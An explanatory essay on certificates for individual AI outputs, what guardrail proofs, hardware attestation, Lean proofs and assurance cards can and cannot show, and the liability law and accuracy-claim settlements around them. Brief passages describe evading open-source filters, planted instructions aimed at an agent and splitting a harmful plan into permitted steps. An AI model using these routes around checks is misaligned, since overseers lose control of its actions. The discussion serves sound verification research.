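# What a certificate of AI output compliance can promise and who answers for it

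## What a certificate for a single AI output says, and the law that applies when it is wrong

A certificate of AI output compliance, or output certificate, is a statement that one particular answer, document, image or action from an AI system meets a specified rule. Safety laboratories have long issued similar certificates for appliances, accountants for company accounts and inspection bodies for medical devices, and people have gone to court when those certificates were wrong. Output certificates are newer. There appears to be no statute or judgment specifically about them, so a lawyer dealing with a wrong one has to reason from general rules about promises, careless statements and defective products.

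Suppose a hospital's chatbot writes discharge instructions, the sheet a patient takes home after an operation, and every sheet is marked "checked, compliant". One patient's sheet wrongly tells him that he may drive while taking a strong opioid painkiller. He drives, crashes, breaks an arm and knocks down a cyclist. The company that made the mark and put its name to it is the issuer. The hospital is the client, because it pays the issuer to certify its output. The patient is a relying party, meaning someone who acts on the certificate, with or without a contract with the issuer. So is the nurse, who relied on the mark and gave him the sheet without reading it. The cyclist is a bystander, meaning someone harmed by a certified thing without having seen the certificate. If the rule behind the mark required correct medical advice, the mark was also a false clearance, meaning a certificate on an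 output that breaks the rule. The words "checked, compliant" don't show whether the rule required that.

Policy papers more often discuss the system certificate, a statement about a model, product or organisation as a whole. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes a definition along these lines, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. Such a statement could be accurate about the hospital's chatbot even if this patient's discharge sheet was wrong, since the chatbot might give correct driving advice 999 times in 1,000. System certificates also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of leading AI companies, describes certifications that stay valid only while their assumptions hold and that drop automatically, or go to review, after a material change.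 A printed discharge sheet does not change, so the issuer's statement about it was either true or false on the day it was made.

### Five things an issuer can assert

"Checked, compliant" could mean at least five different things. The most modest is that a named check ran before the sheet went out. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can prove this. The AI agent and its guardrail, a filter that screens what goes in and out, run inside a trusted execution environment. This is a walled-off part of a computer that can sign statements about the code it is running. The hardware signs two hashes, or short fingerprints of data, one of the program containing the filter and one of the user's input together with the response. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The researchers tested alterations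 to the filter's code, the signed statement and the response, and verification detected the change in all 210 trials.

In the same experiments, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and about 13% of the examples it passed as safe were unsafe. That 13% would be lower where unsafe text is rarer, but each wrongly passed example could have carried a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the filter, which has to be open source for the scheme to work, and learn to get around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their proof as proof of safety. The filter also would not protect the patient, because it checks for toxic language and not for bad advice about driving.

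An issuer can instead certify that this sheet came from this version of the chatbot, working from this patient's record. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains how a trusted computer, which may rest on secure hardware or on cryptography, can certify that a named program produced a given output from a given input. That would settle a dispute over whether the hospital had quietly swapped in a cheaper model, but not whether the input was true. When the program fetches data from elsewhere, the certificate can confirm only the source. The paper gives the example of a weather site, which may be wrong about rain in New York. If the patient's record omits the opioid, the chatbot may write advice that is sensible given the record but wrong for the patient, and the certificate will still be valid.

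A stronger assertion is that someone has proved a stated property of the output. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, starts from a rule in formal logic and translates it into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. The requirement that two numbers match becomes the square of their difference, and "and" becomes addition. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the dose on the sheet, *d*, equals the prescribed dose, *p*, and that the follow-up date on the sheet, *f*, equals the booked date, *b*. The rule holds exactly when

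(*d* − *p*)² + (*f* − *b*)² = 0

since squares are never negative and the sum can vanish only if both parts do. A cryptographic proof system then produces a short proof that the condition holds, and the recipient can check it without trusting the chatbot or repeating the computation. Gabbay is explicit that the proof does not show the specification to be the right one, a limit that applies equally to machine-checked proofs of other kinds. The hospital's rule contains no clause about driving, so the dangerous sheet passes.

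Some issuers will state a failure rate. *GenOS* (2026), a design for AI systems that write code, puts such numbers in a certificate that accompanies a proposed change, such as a new prompt or model. They include the probability that the statistical bounds behind the certificate fail and, where one is available, an upper limit on how often a guard accepts what it should reject. The issuer can also record that a guard has no such support. These numbers describe the process as a whole. If one discharge sheet in 1,000 is wrong and the hospital prints 50,000 a year, about 50 patients a year go home with a wrong sheet that bears the mark, and none of them can tell from the rate that theirs is wrong. The rate is also reliable only to the extent that this year's patients resemble the cases in the issuer's test.

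Finally, the mark may mean that a named person reviewed the output. The reliability of that review depends heavily on what information the person had and how long they took. A pharmacist who sees the sheet without the medication list can approve the driving advice in good faith even if it is wrong. The reviewer's signature may do as much to determine who is responsible for an error as to prevent it. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that a clinician who receives adequate information about a system's uncertainty, sources and scope stays responsible for verifying its advice. Under this argument, responsibility shifts back to the supplier if the supplier conceals that information or overstates the system's certainty.

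An issuer could combine all five and still not show that "this output is safe". In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if outsiders cannot reproducibly check it, or if it goes further than the structure of the evidence supports. They are writing about whole models, and they accept that testing can support narrow claims, such as a limit on measured bias, but deny that it can show the absence of a hidden objective. The second half of their definition also applies to the discharge sheet. Calling the sheet "safe" means that nothing in it or missing from it will hurt this patient. Evidence that a filter ran or that two doses match does not support that claim, so an honest issuer would print the narrower statement.

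### The law when the mark is wrong

Wording also matters in law, because a statement of fact can bind the person who makes it in ways that an opinion usually does not. *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate) is a section of New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that American states have adopted. Under this section, a seller's statement of fact or promise about goods becomes a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never uses the word "guarantee", but mere opinion or commendation does not. "A pharmacist read this sheet" is a statement of fact, while "Excellent instructions" is commendation. "Compliant" is a statement of fact if the reader can tell which rule the issuer meant, and is closer to praise if not, so a cautious issuer has a reason not to name the rule.

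An express warranty is a promise or statement of fact about goods or services that the law holds its maker to. If the vendor sold the chatbot to the hospital on the promise that every marked sheet had passed a check against the hospital's drug rules, and some had not, the hospital has a claim without proving carelessness. The New York provision covers only goods, and a hosted chatbot or a checking service may not count as goods, though the hospital could still sue for breach of an ordinary contract term. The provision also applies only to what a seller tells a buyer, and the patient bought nothing from the vendor.

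The law adds an implied warranty to a sale even if nobody states it. Under American sales law, a merchant's goods must be fit for ordinary use. If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's expertise, the goods must also be fit for that purpose. A vendor who knows that the hospital wants software for discharge instructions may have given this second warranty without printing any mark. According to the *Comments to Official Text*, the commentary on the code, implied warranties arise from the situation itself "unless unmistakably negated".

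Negligent misrepresentation is liability for a false statement, made without reasonable care, to someone entitled to rely on it, and it requires no sale. American courts use two versions, both from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the country's case law. Section 311 covers physical harm. It protects the person who acts on the false information and third persons whom the speaker should expect that action to endanger, so both the patient and the cyclist could try suing the hospital under it. To succeed against the issuer, they would have to show that the mark itself was false. If "checked" meant that a toxicity filter ran, and the filter did run, the issuer will reply that it told the truth.

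That reply may fail if the certificate told only half the truth. In the Supreme Court of California's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers had praised a school administrator without reservation while allegedly knowing of complaints of sexual misconduct. A pupil at his next school alleged that he assaulted her. The court let her misrepresentation claims go ahead because employers who chose to praise him had to disclose the facts that materially qualified the praise. By the same reasoning, an issuer that knows its filter misses nearly half of unsafe text and still prints "checked, compliant" has told a half-truth. The analogy is loose, though, because the employers allegedly knew of complaints about this particular man, whereas the issuer knows only the filter's average miss rate.

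A claim for negligent undertaking depends on how the checking was done, whatever the wording of the mark. Under section 324A of the Restatement, someone who takes on a service for another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that it is necessary for the protection of third persons, must perform it with reasonable care. The claimant must show that carelessness led to physical harm, and also that it increased the risk, that the issuer had taken over a duty the hospital owed to the injured person, or that the harm came from someone's reliance on the work. If the hospital stopped paying a pharmacist to read the sheets once the marks appeared, reliance is easy to show, even if the injured person never saw the mark. The patient still has the easier claim, since a court might doubt that checking medical text is a service for the protection of cyclists. The rule is still in use, and a recent opinion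 from the Delaware Courts cites a June 2025 ruling as authority that the state has adopted it.

Strict product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026), a French trade-press article, concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The patient with the broken arm would thus have a way to claim against whoever sold the chatbot. Claiming against the certificate's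 issuer would be harder, since it sold a verdict on the chatbot's text and not the chatbot.

Europe has no common AI liability rules for claims outside that directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive and the renewed calls for legislation. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Stanciuc reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back.

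American law also makes ActuIA's distinction between injury and lost money. Pure economic loss is loss of money without injury to a person or damage to property, and negligence law gives narrower remedies for it. The other version of negligent misrepresentation, section 552 of the Restatement, covers false information that someone supplies to guide others in their business transactions. Only those whom the supplier meant to guide, or knew that the recipient meant to guide, in that transaction or one much like it can claim. The casebook chapter *Economic Harm* reprints the judgment in which Massachusetts's highest court adopted this test for auditors and rejected liability to every foreseeable reader as too open-ended. Suppose the hospital tells the issuer that it will use the marks to get a cheaper policy from a liability insurer. An insurer that cuts its premium because of the marks is probably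 in the group that can claim, even if the issuer never learned its name, but a bank that later lends to the hospital because of them probably isn't.

Ordinary people fare worse under this test. If the sheet had wrongly told the patient to stay off work for six weeks instead of two, he would have lost a month's pay without any physical injury, and his recovery would be hard to call a business transaction. The law firm Severson describes a California claim over a certificate that poultry came from humanely raised chickens. The plaintiff had suffered no physical injury and so could not use section 311. That left only section 552, which limits who can claim.

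Issuers and vendors try to reduce this exposure with a disclaimer, a term that denies or limits responsibility. For example, the privacy association IAPP, which published Pliauskaite's chart on product liability, disclaims any warranty that the chart is accurate. A disclaimer can remove an implied warranty if it is clear enough, but it works less well against an express one. The official commentary treats a form's standard disclaimer as "repugnant" to terms that the parties bargained over, so an issuer that sells the hospital the words "checked, compliant" cannot safely disclaim them in small print. A disclaimer in the hospital's contract also does not ordinarily bind the cyclist, who did not agree to it.

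An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss if a stated event happens. For example, the issuer might agree to reimburse the hospital for whatever it has to pay patients over a marked sheet that breaks the rule. The hospital remains liable to the patient and takes the risk that the issuer cannot pay. It need not prove that the issuer was careless, only that the event happened, so the definition of the event is the main point to negotiate. An indemnity that applies only when the filter did not run would not cover a wrong sheet that the filter had checked, whereas one that applies whenever the sheet is wrong would.

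### What is on offer in late 2026

Researchers have published several designs for output certificates, and AI vendors sell some of the parts. In *Beyond Training*, a feasibility survey dated 10 September, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems while they are in use. One is a hardware-backed certificate that ties each output to its input, the exact model weights and the secure environment in which the model ran. Ansari found no vendor selling one. The survey used May 2026 documentation for four suppliers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock, so a smaller firm might sell one. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater rechecked seven of them, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

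Ansari put the full certificate in the category "requires R&D", meaning that key components are missing and may take roughly five to ten years to develop. Secure hardware exists and cloud companies rent it out, but none of the four suppliers offers it as part of its standard model service. The secure enclave in Jin and colleagues' working system likewise covers only the filter program and the calls that program makes, while the language model runs on an outside company's servers. Purely cryptographic proofs that a large model ran correctly don't need special hardware, but according to Ansari they require orders of magnitude too much computation to be commercially viable.

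A hospital can buy narrower services today. All four suppliers filter outputs in some form. Anthropic and Google sign pieces of a model's intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can detect tampering when the text is sent back, but the signature does not cover the whole process behind the final answer. All four can also return citations to the documents a model drew on, but the model writes those citations itself and nobody signs them.

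## A proof-based certificate for each model response: the Universal Assurance Card

A vendor could attach to each response a record of how well the evidence supports it, instead of citations that nobody signs. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, May 2026) describes a design for this. Its main component is the Universal Assurance Card, a machine-readable record of about 1.5 kilobytes that would give each response one of four verdicts. "Certified" means the response passed every required check. "Partial" means some less important stage went unchecked, and the card names that stage. "Residue" means the system removed what it could not certify and released the rest. "Abstain" means the system released nothing, and the card lists the reasons.

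The card does not yet exist as working software. Koomullil has specified its fields and the rule for which verdicts are consistent with them, but has not compiled them into the accompanying code. The 22 kinds of smaller certificate that would feed into the card compile, and Koomullil has run trials of three of them. Koomullil works at a company called Ascendr, and commercial users of the code need a separate licence from Koomullil.

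### What the proof covers

The certificates are written in Lean, a programming language in which people state theorems together with their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Lean can also list a proof's axioms, which are the statements assumed without proof. That list matters because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of any proof. Koomullil counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and the assumptions the certificate declares.

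Lean's kernel cannot assess a paragraph of medical advice, so the design divides the system at what Koomullil calls the trust boundary. On one side, language models write the answer, split it into claims and score each claim against documents. On the other, Lean checks fixed calculations on those scores. Anyone who receives a certificate can repeat the Lean check in about a second on a laptop, without access to the model or the prompt.

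Koomullil distinguishes two meanings of "verified". Computational verification proves that a stated specification holds, given the inputs, for example that the supported claims make up exactly 82.3% of an answer by weight. Semantic verification would prove that the answer is right about the world, for example that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief sound, and the design doesn't attempt it. Suppose an AI judge checks the discharge sheet that told a patient he could drive while on an opioid, and gives the driving claim a contradiction score of 0.1, where the cut-off is 0.5. Lean can prove that 0.1 is below 0.5 and that the system followed its own rule in letting the claim through, but not that 0.1 was the right score.

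### One answer, from draft to verdict

Koomullil illustrates the design with a clinical example that uses invented figures. A doctor asks whether a 62-year-old with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and severe kidney disease can take one of the newer blood thinners. The system retrieves treatment guidelines, the patient's chart, the hospital's drug list and data on drug interactions, then drafts an answer recommending apixaban.

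A second call to a language model splits the draft into twelve claims and gives each a weight. Because this step could leave out a problematic claim, by mistake or by design, the system joins the claims back together and tests whether the result reduces to the same standard form as the draft.

Another model then compares each claim with each retrieved passage and gives the pair scores for support, contradiction and irrelevance that add up to 1. The system takes each claim's highest support and contradiction scores across the passages and compares each with a cut-off. A claim is supported if only its support score reaches the cut-off, contradicted if only its contradiction score does, contested if both do, and unknown if neither does.

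The system adds up the weights and works out what share of the answer is supported (*W*⁺), contradicted (*W*⁻) and contested (*W*±). It releases the answer only if

*W*⁺ ≥ *θ*ₑ and *W*⁻ + *W*± ≤ *θ*ᵣ

where *θ*ₑ is the least support it will accept and *θ*ᵣ the most contradiction, here 5%. One claim in the draft is that the patient's kidney function, measured at 22, is within the range for apixaban. The drug's label, which the system itself retrieved, requires at least 25 for the standard dose. The claim gets a contradiction score of 0.89. It carries 8% of the weight, which is over the limit, so the system blocks the draft. A system that counted only support would have reported 92% and might have released it.

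Blocking a whole answer because of one bad claim would also discard the good ones, so the system next looks for the set of claims with the greatest total weight that passes every rule. It drops the kidney claim and keeps the other eleven. A separate rule stops the system from ordering apixaban at the standard dose. The card gives the verdict "Residue", shows that 92% of the weight was retained, and lists the dropped claim. Each customer sets its own policy for which cards to accept. Koomullil's sample policy for clinical use requires 95% support, so it would accept this answer only as a residue and only after a clinician had signed it off.

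Removing a false claim can leave an answer that misleads in another way. In the example, the released text warns that the standard dose is outside the label and that the patient needs a lower dose or another drug. Deletion cannot produce that warning, and Koomullil does not explain which part of the system writes it. Without the warning, the doctor would read a recommendation for apixaban with the sentence about kidneys missing. In a smaller example in the same paper, the rules remove three of five claims: a contradicted allergy check, the drug recommendation that depended on it and an unsupported follow-up schedule. The remaining two are a diagnosis and a dose frequency for a drug that the answer no longer names.

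The card lists what the system dropped, but a patient would normally see only the sheet. An issuer that marked the shortened text "certified" and left the list in a file could face the half-truth argument from *Randi W.*, the case of the over-praised school administrator. The argument would be stronger here than against the issuer of a filter mark, because this issuer's own records would show the problem with this particular answer.

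"Certified" also means less than a buyer might expect. The consistency rule for that verdict requires that no stage went unchecked, no claim is contradicted, the question was in scope and the safety checks passed. The rule allows contested claims and expired cards, because Koomullil deliberately left both to the customer's policy. A "Certified" card could therefore accompany an answer with a lightly weighted claim that one document supports and another contradicts. A hospital buying such cards would want the contract to name the policy as well as the verdict.

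### The five assumptions that nobody has proved

Each certificate lists the assumptions it depends on. Some are mathematics that someone could eventually prove in Lean, but five are not, because they concern the meaning of language, a model's reliability or how a company ran the model. Koomullil specifies the evidence a user of the system should keep for each, and treats a certificate without that evidence as unauditable even if Lean accepts every proof. Koomullil does not say who should sign for the evidence, so the last column below gives the party that seems best placed to do so.

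| Assumption | Evidence the design asks for | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| The rewordings used to test the system keep the meaning of the text, and the other edits change it | Labels showing which texts are equivalent, reviewed every quarter | The supplier of the rewording tool, backed by human readers |
| The AI judge scores support and contradiction correctly | Agreement with experts on documents from the field, reviewed monthly and after any change of judge or documents | The judge's supplier, together with experts such as the hospital's pharmacists |
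| The list of claims says the same as the answer | Tests of whether answers can be rebuilt from their claims | The issuer, which runs the splitter |
| The confidence figure for each reasoning step is no higher than its real chance of being right | Comparison with human grading of the steps | The supplier of the scoring model, backed by the graders |
| Repeated samples from a model are independent of one another | Logs and cryptographic commitments for every call | The company that runs the model |

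Checking the discharge sheet would depend mainly on the judge and the splitter. If the sheet tells the patient that he may drive, the judge has to detect that a label's warning about drowsiness contradicts this. If the sheet doesn't mention driving, there is no claim to score, so even a perfect judge and splitter would pass it without the warning he needed.

The certificate depends just as heavily on the documents being true, which is not among the five. Koomullil accepts that a system drawing on propaganda would produce well-supported propaganda. Only whoever at the hospital chose the guidelines and drug labels is in a position to vouch for them.

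Koomullil intends the list of assumptions for use in contracts, which may be its most practical feature. A hospital could ask the vendor to warrant that the judge agrees with the hospital's own pharmacists at a stated rate, though advertised accuracy rates have also caused legal trouble. Without such an express warranty, the vendor could respond that it had proved everything it claimed to.

### How the checks performed

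Koomullil tested the check that compares answers with evidence, using HotpotQA, a public set of questions that mostly require facts from more than one passage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers of one to three sentences from the correct passages. GPT-5 then altered a claim in each of 300 answers, for example by negating it. The test used the 264 altered answers for which at least two of three models agreed that the passages contradicted the altered claim, along with 203 unaltered answers. The check blocked all 264 altered answers and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the unaltered ones (about 13). A simpler method based on how similar an answer was to its passages had to block 26.6% of the unaltered answers to catch every altered one.

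The 6.4% comes from a lenient setting, under which an answer could pass with only half its weight supported. At the 90% support level that Koomullil had registered in advance, the check wrongly blocked 22.7% of sound answers, and it blocked the same share at 95%, the level in the sample clinical policy. Under that policy, the system might therefore block more than a fifth of a hospital's sound answers, if it performed on the hospital's documents as it did on HotpotQA.

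A simplified check that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4% of the others. Most of the protection in this trial seems to have come from the AI judge spotting contradictions. The Lean proof adds little here, because it proves that a released answer has totals within the limits, which follows directly from how the design defines a releasable answer. It does stop an issuer from reporting totals that don't follow from the scores, for instance by declaring that nothing was contradicted when something was.

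The trial's design also favored the judge. GPT-5 wrote the alterations, scored the claims and served on the panel that had already removed the doubtful cases. The system always received the correct passages, so the trial did not test what happens when the search fails to find the opioid's label. Koomullil had rewritten three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. Even without these problems, a result of 264 out of 264 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence.

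The next trial concerned that search. Systems that look up documents by meaning usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. Small changes of wording ought to move the numbers less than changes of meaning do. If *E*(*x*) is the embedding of a text *x*, Koomullil defines

*R*²inv = the largest value of ‖*E*(*x*′) − *E*(*x*)‖² over a set of rewordings *x*′

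*R*²sig = the smallest value of ‖*E*(*x*″) − *E*(*x*)‖² over a set of edits *x*″ that change the meaning

and the condition is that *R*²sig − *R*²inv is greater than zero. In other words, even the mildest change of meaning has to move the text further than the heaviest rewording.

GPT-5 wrote 25 rewordings and 15 changes of meaning for each of 209 short HotpotQA questions. The condition held for 30% of the questions with an embedding model from OpenAI and for 20% with an open one, against targets of 80% and 60%. The results were worst when a heavy rewording was compared with a change to a single detail, such as a date or a number. Koomullil names clinical dosage as a field where that would matter. The condition held far more often for longer passages. In a test of 64 paragraphs of around 110 tokens (word fragments), it held for all of them with the OpenAI model and for 63 with the open one.

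But meeting the condition did not keep the search results stable. When GPT-5 reworded the long passages, the ten documents that the search returned changed 63% of the time with the OpenAI model and 73% with the open one. The certificate was a poor predictor of these changes. A doctor who rephrased a question could get an answer checked against different evidence, even though the card showed a reassuring stability figure both times.

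The last trial tested actions. The language model can only propose an action, and a small program checks the proposal against written conditions before carrying it out. A deletion might require, for example, that the file is in a permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old. Koomullil had planned to trick GPT-5 into unsafe actions with planted instructions, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of the time, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe proposals directly. The program blocked 12 (67%), while a simple deny-list, which rejects commands that match forbidden patterns, blocked 5 (28%). Neither wrongly blocked any of six legitimate deletions and similar actions, although six is too few to show much.

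The target had been 95%. Five of the six proposals that got through were deletions within the rules' limit of five, and the sixth moved a recently changed file under a rule with no condition about age. Koomullil argues that 12 out of 13 is the fairer figure, counting only the proposals aimed at something the rules covered. That is a reasonable way to judge the program, but a customer would care about all 18. Each of the six could have carried a certificate with a valid proof. These action certificates declare no unproved assumptions, but they still cleared actions that their designer had listed as unsafe, because a person had written the conditions too loosely.

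A card is cheap to check but may be expensive to produce. Koomullil has not measured the cost of producing one, but guesses that the most thorough settings would cost 5 to 20 times as much as an ordinary response. The design is meant for work in which a mistake costs at least about ten times as much as the check. Discharge instructions might qualify, since one crash costs far more than many thousands of checked sheets.

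### Signatures from hardware and institutions

The scores on a card come from models that the issuer says it ran, and secure hardware can show that the issuer did run them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that goes beyond proving that a filter ran. An auditor and a developer load a safety test and a model into secure hardware, which runs the test, signs the score and adds it to a public log. When a user later sends a prompt, the hardware signs a record that links the model, its test score, the prompt and the response.

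This amounts to a system certificate attached to a single output. The user learns that the answer came from a model with a certain score, but not how this answer would have scored. In the prototype, a small Llama model running on Amazon's secure hardware gave toxic responses in 2.4% of cases in one test, and any of those responses could have carried a genuine record. The user also has to trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the scheme on several makers' hardware so that users can choose which to trust, but a break in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the test. Their version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, though they expect secure graphics processors to narrow the gap greatly.

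Hardware can also sign a verdict on whether a particular action is legal, which is closer to what "compliant" suggests. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that checks each step an AI agent proposes against the EU's data protection law or the US health privacy law. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company, a different legal provision would apply and the outcome would change. A language model decides whether each step complies. The secure hardware records which model was used and what it decided, but the paper describes the accuracy of the decision as "empirically evaluated and not proven". A regulator who checks the signature can confirm that the model returned "compliant", but the signature would be valid even if the model had misapplied the law.

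The signer can also be an institution. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from how doctors prescribe controlled drugs, which requires a patient record, an interaction check and a valid licence, each from a separate source. To prescribe, an AI agent would first declare the prescription and receive a random identifier. It would then collect a signed statement from each source, tied to that identifier and carrying an expiry time. A central program checks the signatures, identifier and dates, confirms that no statement is missing, and applies a fixed policy. The agent cannot forge the statements because it does not hold the signing keys.

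Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the program checks whether a source signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true. A stolen key would defeat the scheme, as it can defeat the signing of photographs. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that are each permitted, much as five separate deletions each stayed within the limit in Koomullil's trial.

For an injured patient, though, an institution's signature is more useful than a score on a card. If a drug-interaction service carelessly signs a statement that a dangerous combination is safe, the patient can identify a specific false statement and the organisation that made it, as a claim for negligent misrepresentation requires. A card might instead show a contradiction score of 0.04 from a language model. The patient would first have to argue about whose statement that was, since one company may have supplied the model,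 another run it and a third issued the card. He would then have to show that such a score can be false at all.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a certificate that anyone can rerun

Some AI outputs can carry a much stronger certificate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code.

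A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

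*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. Rubinstein also published the scripts, so sceptics can repeat the work instead of taking the communities' word for it.

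The Riemann proof declares none of the five assumptions behind Koomullil's certificates. A recipient has to trust the checker, though they can use several, and has to read the theorem's statement correctly. Someone could define "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean to mean that two plus two is four, prove that, and publish code that compiles, so the statement had to be compared with Mathlib's. The recipient does not have to trust Claude or Alpöge, or understand the argument. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, a 265-page draft, still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove.

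An output can have a certificate this strong if the whole rule can be written formally and the output contains everything needed to check it. A mathematical proof qualifies, and so can software with a precise specification. A discharge sheet qualifies only in part because, as with Gabbay's dose check, someone would still have to vouch for the record. If the nurse reran the Lean check on the patient's card, she would confirm the arithmetic behind the verdict, but she would still have to look up the drug herself to find out whether he could safely drive. The mark on the sheet was supposed to save her that step.

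## Advertised accuracy rates: Pieces Technologies and Workado

Few buyers of AI text can get a certificate whose checks they can rerun themselves, so vendors often offer an accuracy rate instead. American regulators have challenged two such rates, one that Pieces Technologies advertised for its AI-written hospital patient summaries and one that Workado advertised for a tool that distinguishes human writing from AI writing. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether either rate was true.

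### Pieces: fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises a patient's condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. In August 2023 it announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that a model presents as fact. The company also said it guaranteed this rate by contract, which would make the rate an express warranty or something close to one.

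Pieces' later advertising gave a rate a hundred times lower than its 2023 announcement did. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports two figures from the settlement, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a severe rate below 1 per 100,000, which are equal. Over the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces had announced by then, the 2023 rate would allow up to 5,400 severe errors and the later rate up to 54. The notation makes mistakes easy, since the 2023 announcement also wrote its rate as "<.001", and adding a percent sign to that number would make it a hundred times smaller.

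Texas investigated Pieces under its consumer protection law. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General described the company's metrics as "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive to hospitals, at least four of which were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The release gave no corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company maintained that its rate was accurate under a system that classifies errors by severity, and pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying them.

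As that defence shows, the reported rate depends on how the vendor defines "severe". A vendor can report a lower rate of severe errors by classing wrong driving advice as moderate, without correcting any discharge sheets. A hallucination rate may also exclude omissions, such as a missing warning about driving.

The settlement imposed no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. For five years, Pieces must define any accuracy metric it advertises and explain how it calculated it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy, and must tell customers about its training data, the product's known risks and the misuses that make errors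 more likely. According to the company, the Attorney General can end the agreement after one year if Pieces asks.

### Workado: 98.3% on the wrong kind of text

The dispute over Workado left a fuller record of the evidence behind its advertised accuracy rate. According to the *Complaint* filed by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy and could recognize text from systems including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Customers could check unlimited text for $49 a month. The detector colored suspicious sentences red or orange and text that did not read as AI-generated green, so the green marking was in effect a small certificate for each sentence.

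Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had trained for an undergraduate thesis and put online with their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from their results on academic text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and their model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, but the company ran no tests on such text. It also told customers that the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

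When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave 53% as the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. But 53% is the share of AI-written text the detector caught. Accuracy also counts correct verdicts on human text, so the comparable figure is 74.5%. The complaint's comparison with a coin toss also leaves out human text, half of which a coin would wrongly flag. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI samples, the detector passed about 96% of the human samples, but about a third of the samples it passed as human were AI-written.

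The FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in August 2025 and lasts at least 20 years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing under the order. The company may not make any claim about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses, and any tables of correct and incorrect verdicts. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must send the FTC a compliance report after one year and in each of the next three years.

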